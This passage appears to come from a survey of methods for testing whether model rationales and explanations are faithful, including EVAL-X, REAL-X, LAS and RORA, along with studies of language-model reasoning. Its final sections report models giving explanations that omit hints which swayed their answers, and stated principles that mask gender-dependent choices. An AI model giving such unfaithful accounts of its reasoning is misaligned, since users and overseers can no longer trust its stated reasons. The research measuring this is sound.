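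A selector can also encode its prediction in sensible words, for example by classifying the whole review and then picking its three most positive or most negative words to match. Zheng and colleagues, who describe this case, also tested how two trained models select words from film reviews. They replaced single words with close synonyms, such as "piece" with "slice", and kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale changed in 23% of these cases for the design of Lei and colleagues and in 34% for a more accurate successor, where about 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who had seen ten examples predicted the changes little better than chance, getting 45 of 80 answers right when guessing would give about 40. This instability makes encoding hard to rule out by looking at examples, though it doesn't prove that encoding occurs.

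Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, explain how joint training could accidentally create a code between the selector and the predictor. Suppose a selector happens to pick full stops slightly more often from positive reviews. The predictor learns that a full stop means "positive", and training then rewards the selector for picking more of them from positive reviews. This can happen even if full stops and labels are unrelated in the training data. In a beer review they chose as an illustration, a model's entire rationale for "positive" was a full stop.

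To test the first step, they trained a selector to pick about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests it had largely memorised accidental patterns. But a predictor that learns such patterns can still steer a selector towards them when the two train together.

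### Checking for encoding with EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues proposed checking rationales with EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on inputs from which each feature is randomly removed with 50% probability. The pattern of missing features therefore carries no information about the label, so EVAL-X can't learn to predict the label from that pattern. Researchers then give EVAL-X the rationales from the model under test. If its accuracy is far below that model's, the selected features probably did not contain enough evidence for the prediction. On the single pixels selected by L2X, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

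But Hsia and colleagues passed the check with two methods that choose a rationale after the prediction, without using information about how the classifier reached it. One counts how often each word appears in training reviews with each label, then picks the words most typical of the predicted label. On Movies, the classifier's accuracy was 92.5%. EVAL-X scored 83.7% on ten-word rationales and 92.4% on hundred-word ones, both within the 10% drop that Hsia and colleagues allowed. Shorter rationales failed, scoring 61.5% with one word and 77.6% with five.

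The other method queries EVAL-X and picks any word to which EVAL-X assigns the predicted label. With direct access to EVAL-X, a single word matches the classifier's accuracy exactly. For the case without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X and combined their votes, and rationales of 50 words or more passed.

The word-counting method shows a limit of EVAL-X. Words typical of negative reviews are evidence that a review is negative, so EVAL-X is right to predict the label from them, even if they played no part in the classifier's decision. EVAL-X can expose a comma or a blank pixel that serves as a code, but it can't establish that a classifier relied on sensible words. Hase and colleagues make the related criticism that EVAL-X is a different model from the classifier under test, so its scores may not reflect faithfulness to that classifier.

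### Repairs to selector training

REAL-X, also from Jethani and colleagues, prevents the selector and predictor from learning a shared code. It trains the predictor on random selections of features, so the selector has to find features that this predictor can use. In the artificial datasets, REAL-X selected the switch feature every time. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8%, and EVAL-X scored 86.7% on its selections. The EVAL-X score is not a fully independent check, because EVAL-X is also trained on random selections.

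The drawback is that the predictor must handle every possible selection of words, and the number of selections doubles with each extra word. This may be a serious problem for long texts. In a 2023 study by Jethani and colleagues, REAL-X failed to train on hospital discharge summaries under all five penalty settings tested.

Liu and colleagues keep joint training but add an attacker, a second selector that looks for fragments of a review that make the predictor choose the wrong label. If a full stop has come to mean "positive", the attacker can pick full stops from negative reviews. The predictor then learns to give such fragments a probability of 50%, which weakens the code. Mixed reviews are harder to handle because the attacker may pick a genuine compliment from a negative review. They argue that the predictor will still treat compliments as positive, with a probability of at least 75%,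 as long as compliments are at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

In all nine comparisons on beer reviews, the attacker improved the standard model's agreement with human rationales, with the largest gain raising F1 from 48.8 to 57.8. Better agreement shows only that the rationales became more plausible to people. The attacker's success rate also fell to around 50%, which is more direct evidence that the predictor had stopped using the patterns the attacker could find.

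Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, change what the predictor sees in place of unselected features. A fixed blank shows exactly where the gaps are, and the pattern of gaps can carry a code. Their system blends each feature with a random value of the same feature from the data:

new value = m × original value + (1 − m) × random value,

where m is between 0 and 1 and is higher for features that the selector considers important. They show that leakage is impossible in an idealised version, where m is always 0 or 1 and the random values fit the selected ones perfectly. The practical version draws each value independently. It still found the switch feature in a median of 100% of cases on three artificial datasets, compared with about 58% for L2X.

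Ellinson and colleagues tested the system on artificial data, bank records, digits and gene measurements, but not on text. They argue that a predictor could exploit the independent draws only by learning which values normally occur together and detecting the ones that don't fit. A pretrained language model has already learned much about which words occur together, so it might easily distinguish random replacements from the original words of a review.

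## Does a written explanation tell an observer more than the answer?

Deletion tests only work on rationales made of words from the input, so they can't score a free-text rationale like "The reviewer was disappointed by the film's length." Researchers usually test whether such an explanation helps a simulator predict the model's output. But "This is a negative review" passes that test easily because it states the label. Hase and colleagues introduced *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS) in 2020 to keep explanations that leak the label from dominating the results.

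### The LAS score

For each case, the simulator predicts the model's output three times: from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the prediction from the explanation alone is correct, the case counts as leaking. LAS averages the simulator's gain in accuracy from the explanation over the two groups, giving each the same weight:

LAS = ½ × (gain in leaking cases + gain in non-leaking cases).

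Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the label. In these cases, the explanation raises the number of correct predictions from 60 to 76, a gain of 20 percentage points. In the other 20 cases, it lowers the number from 12 to 8, a loss of 20 points. Total accuracy rises 12 points, from 72% to 84%, but LAS is 0 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

The leaking cases would usually determine a plain average, because even human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI.

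They tested four ways of combining predictions with explanations, all built from the 220-million-parameter version of the language model T5. Two designs write the explanation from the input alone, and two write it for a particular label. Another T5 model acted as the simulator. During its training, the researchers sometimes hid the input or the explanation so it would learn to predict from either one. Without this step, it relied too heavily on explanations.

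| Source of the explanations | LAS, CoS-E | Simulator accuracy, CoS-E | LAS, e-SNLI | Simulator accuracy, e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.73 | 90.11% | 4.31 | 98.36% |
| Model that explains every possible label, then picks one | 10.32 | 88.53% | 6.74 | 99.84% |
| Model that picks a label, then explains it | −1.31 | 92.31% | 4.34 | 99.97% |
| Model that explains first, then picks a label | 3.76 | 82.21% | 0.55 | 93.87% |
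| Model that labels and explains separately | −7.07 | 81.05% | −15.83 | 93.72% |

On CoS-E, the simulator was more accurate with explanations from the model that picks a label first than with human explanations, but that model's LAS was slightly negative. Its explanations leaked the label about as often as human ones (86% of the time). A negative LAS means that explanations made the simulator less accurate in at least one of the two groups, most likely the non-leaking one.

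Hase and colleagues also trained this model to help the simulator while penalising leakage. Its leakage rate fell to 75% and its LAS rose to 3.08, but the rise was not statistically significant.

### Comparison with human judgments

To check whether T5 could stand in for a person, three of the researchers did the simulator's task themselves on 600 cases. They agreed with T5 about leakage in 78% of cases, with a rank correlation of 0.53. The correlation for the explanation's effect was only 0.29. When an explanation corrected T5's prediction, it also corrected the person's only 31% of the time. Often the person could already predict the output from the input alone.

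Crowd workers also rated explanations from 1 to 5 on how well they conveyed why someone had picked the answer. These ratings correlated poorly with LAS. The best predictor of a rating was whether T5 could name the output from the explanation alone. When it could, ratings were 0.21 points higher on CoS-E and 0.27 points higher on e-SNLI, even though the instructions told workers to give low ratings to explanations that only repeat the answer. The workers may still have been judging sensibly, since good explanations often leak the answer. But a developer who trains a model on such ratings could end up rewarding leakage.

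How often explanations leak the answer also depends on the reader. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, showed people explanations from the second version of CoS-E without the questions. People named the right answer in 43 of 100 cases, far below T5's 85%. The comparison is rough, because T5 read the first version, which has three answer choices per question instead of five, and people could decline to guess. But T5 had also trained on thousands of explanations and could have learned wording patterns that a person reading a single explanation would miss.

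### Problems with the score

The non-leaking group gets half the weight even when it is tiny. If 97% of explanations leak, each non-leaking case counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. This makes the results unstable. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two other random seeds, the −15.83 in the table became −5.55 and −4.66, and the −1.31 became 0.32 and 6.33, though the ranking of the methods stayed mostly the same. With RoBERTa, another language model, as the simulator, the score for human explanations on e-SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09.

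The yes-or-no definition of leakage seems to be a smaller problem. When Hase and colleagues divided the cases into as many as 100 levels of leakage, the scores typically changed by less than a point.

The name "non-leaking" is also misleading for some cases in that group. One CoS-E question asks when people buy more products. The correct answer is "economic boom", but the human explanation is "being able to use", which is one of the wrong choices. The simulator predicts that wrong choice from the explanation, so the case counts as non-leaking. The group therefore includes both explanations that reveal nothing about the label and explanations that point to a different label.

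A more basic problem is that LAS limits the influence of leaking cases but doesn't remove it. The whole gain within the leaking group may still come from the revealed answer. If every explanation in that group merely states the output and the simulator's accuracy on that group rises from 75% to 100%, LAS goes up by 12.5 points.

Leaking explanations also differ a lot in what they offer besides the answer. For a question about which Spanish-speaking North American country has great coffee, the CoS-E explanation "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" reveals the answer and gives a reason for it. For a question about where to find a cheap book, the explanation "discount shop retail shop" only reveals the answer. One of Sun's collaborators sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations and found that 45% leaked the answer without adding background knowledge, while 7% leaked it and added such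 knowledge. LAS puts both kinds in the same group.

### Removing the leaked words

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tried to measure what an explanation contributes apart from the words that give the label away. Their method has three steps:

- A small classifier learns to predict the label from the explanation alone, and a gradient method marks the words it relies on. The researchers chose a small model because it can't follow the reasoning and so has to use shortcuts.
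- A T5 model rewrites the marked words to suit each possible label. "The answer is True" also becomes "The answer is False", but the correct label attached to the example stays the same.
- An evaluator trains on all these versions, with a penalty that pushes it to ignore whatever differs between them.

The score is the average of

log p(correct label | input, explanation) − log p(correct label | input),

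where the second probability comes from a model that never sees explanations. Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts to answer. They compared the human-written facts with versions that restated the answer.

| Explanation | RORA | Same score without the correction | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | 0.024 |
| Relevant facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.673 | undefined |
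| Question and answer restated as a sentence | 0.043 | 0.505 | 0.131 |
| Answer only | 0.038 | 0.673 | undefined |

Adding the answer to the facts barely changes the RORA score, as it should. LAS is undefined in two rows because every explanation in them leaks the label, which leaves no non-leaking group to average. On a set of more detailed explanations for the CoS-E questions, LAS was higher for the bare answer (0.506) than for the human explanation (0.365).

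RORA's scores also matched human ratings of individual explanations more closely, with a correlation of 0.36, against 0.05 for REV, an earlier score also designed to discount restated answers. But RORA depends on tuning, and a very strong penalty pushes every score towards 0. It could also remove genuine evidence if one word both supports the label and predicts it across the dataset.

RORA measures how well an explanation supports the correct label, so a high score isn't evidence that the model used the reasons in the explanation. LAS measures how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's own output but, like any simulatability score, it doesn't show what caused that output.

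Wiegreffe and colleagues instead tested whether labels and explanations are connected inside the model. A large model could learn to predict labels and to imitate human explanations as two separate skills, and its explanations would then have little to do with its predictions. The researchers studied T5 models that output a label and an explanation together. They added noise to the input to see whether labels and explanations stayed stable or got worse together, and used gradients to check whether the same input words influenced both.

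The models did well on both tests, which is evidence that predicting labels and generating explanations aren't fully separate skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues present this association between labels and explanations as necessary for faithfulness, but it isn't sufficient. In the Iran review, the word "Iran" could influence both the label and the explanation without the explanation mentioning it.

On the second version of CoS-E, human explanations raised a predictor's accuracy in identifying the correct answer by 19.09 points, while the same models' explanations lowered it by 6.06.

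### Explanations from large language models

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is meant to reach the answer, so it can properly include the answer, but LAS would count nearly all such text as leaking. A more useful test cuts the text off before the answer appears, or has the observer predict the model's answer to a different question.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models increasingly long openings of reasoning texts from 12 reasoning models and recorded how often the weaker models reached the correct answer. When the researchers kept only openings in which the correct answer had not yet appeared, the ranking of the 12 models stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. Leaked answers therefore don't explain most of the differences between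 the reasoning models, although a stable ranking doesn't show how much the openings without the answer still help. The test measures whether the reasoning helps to solve the problem, which it could do without being faithful.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a reader predict its answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. On StrategyQA, 81% to 84% of GPT-4's answers to such questions matched what its explanations implied. More plausible explanations did not predict the answers any better.

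In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, classified short profiles of patients, employees and others. Other models then predicted how each one would classify slightly different profiles. The paper added a baseline in which these predictors saw the original answer but no explanation. Because they saw that answer in both conditions, an explanation that merely repeated it could not help. Explanations removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors.

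However, explanations from a different model that had given the same answer provided about nine tenths of this benefit, so most of the gain doesn't require special knowledge of the model being explained. Between 6% and 15% of explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved into the men when the researchers swapped the genders.

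In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also found that explanations helped both people and models predict answers to altered StrategyQA questions. The average gain was about 31 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict more answers without explanations.

But *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit when two Qwen models explained unexpected behavior in open-ended conversations. These cases are harder than classifying a profile, partly because the researchers chose them because they were surprising.

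Researchers can also plant a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether the model acknowledges the hint when it changes the answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight models, some released in early 2026, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A rough keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the final answer would usually miss them.

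A model that often admits to using a hint isn't necessarily faithful, because it could cite the hint every time, even when it made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues therefore included cases where the hint agreed with the answer the model would have given anyway. Before training, the larger Qwen model never named the user's opinion as a reason for its answer. After training on explanations that the researchers had backed with experiments, it named the opinion in 61% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer, but also in 31% of the cases where it had not.
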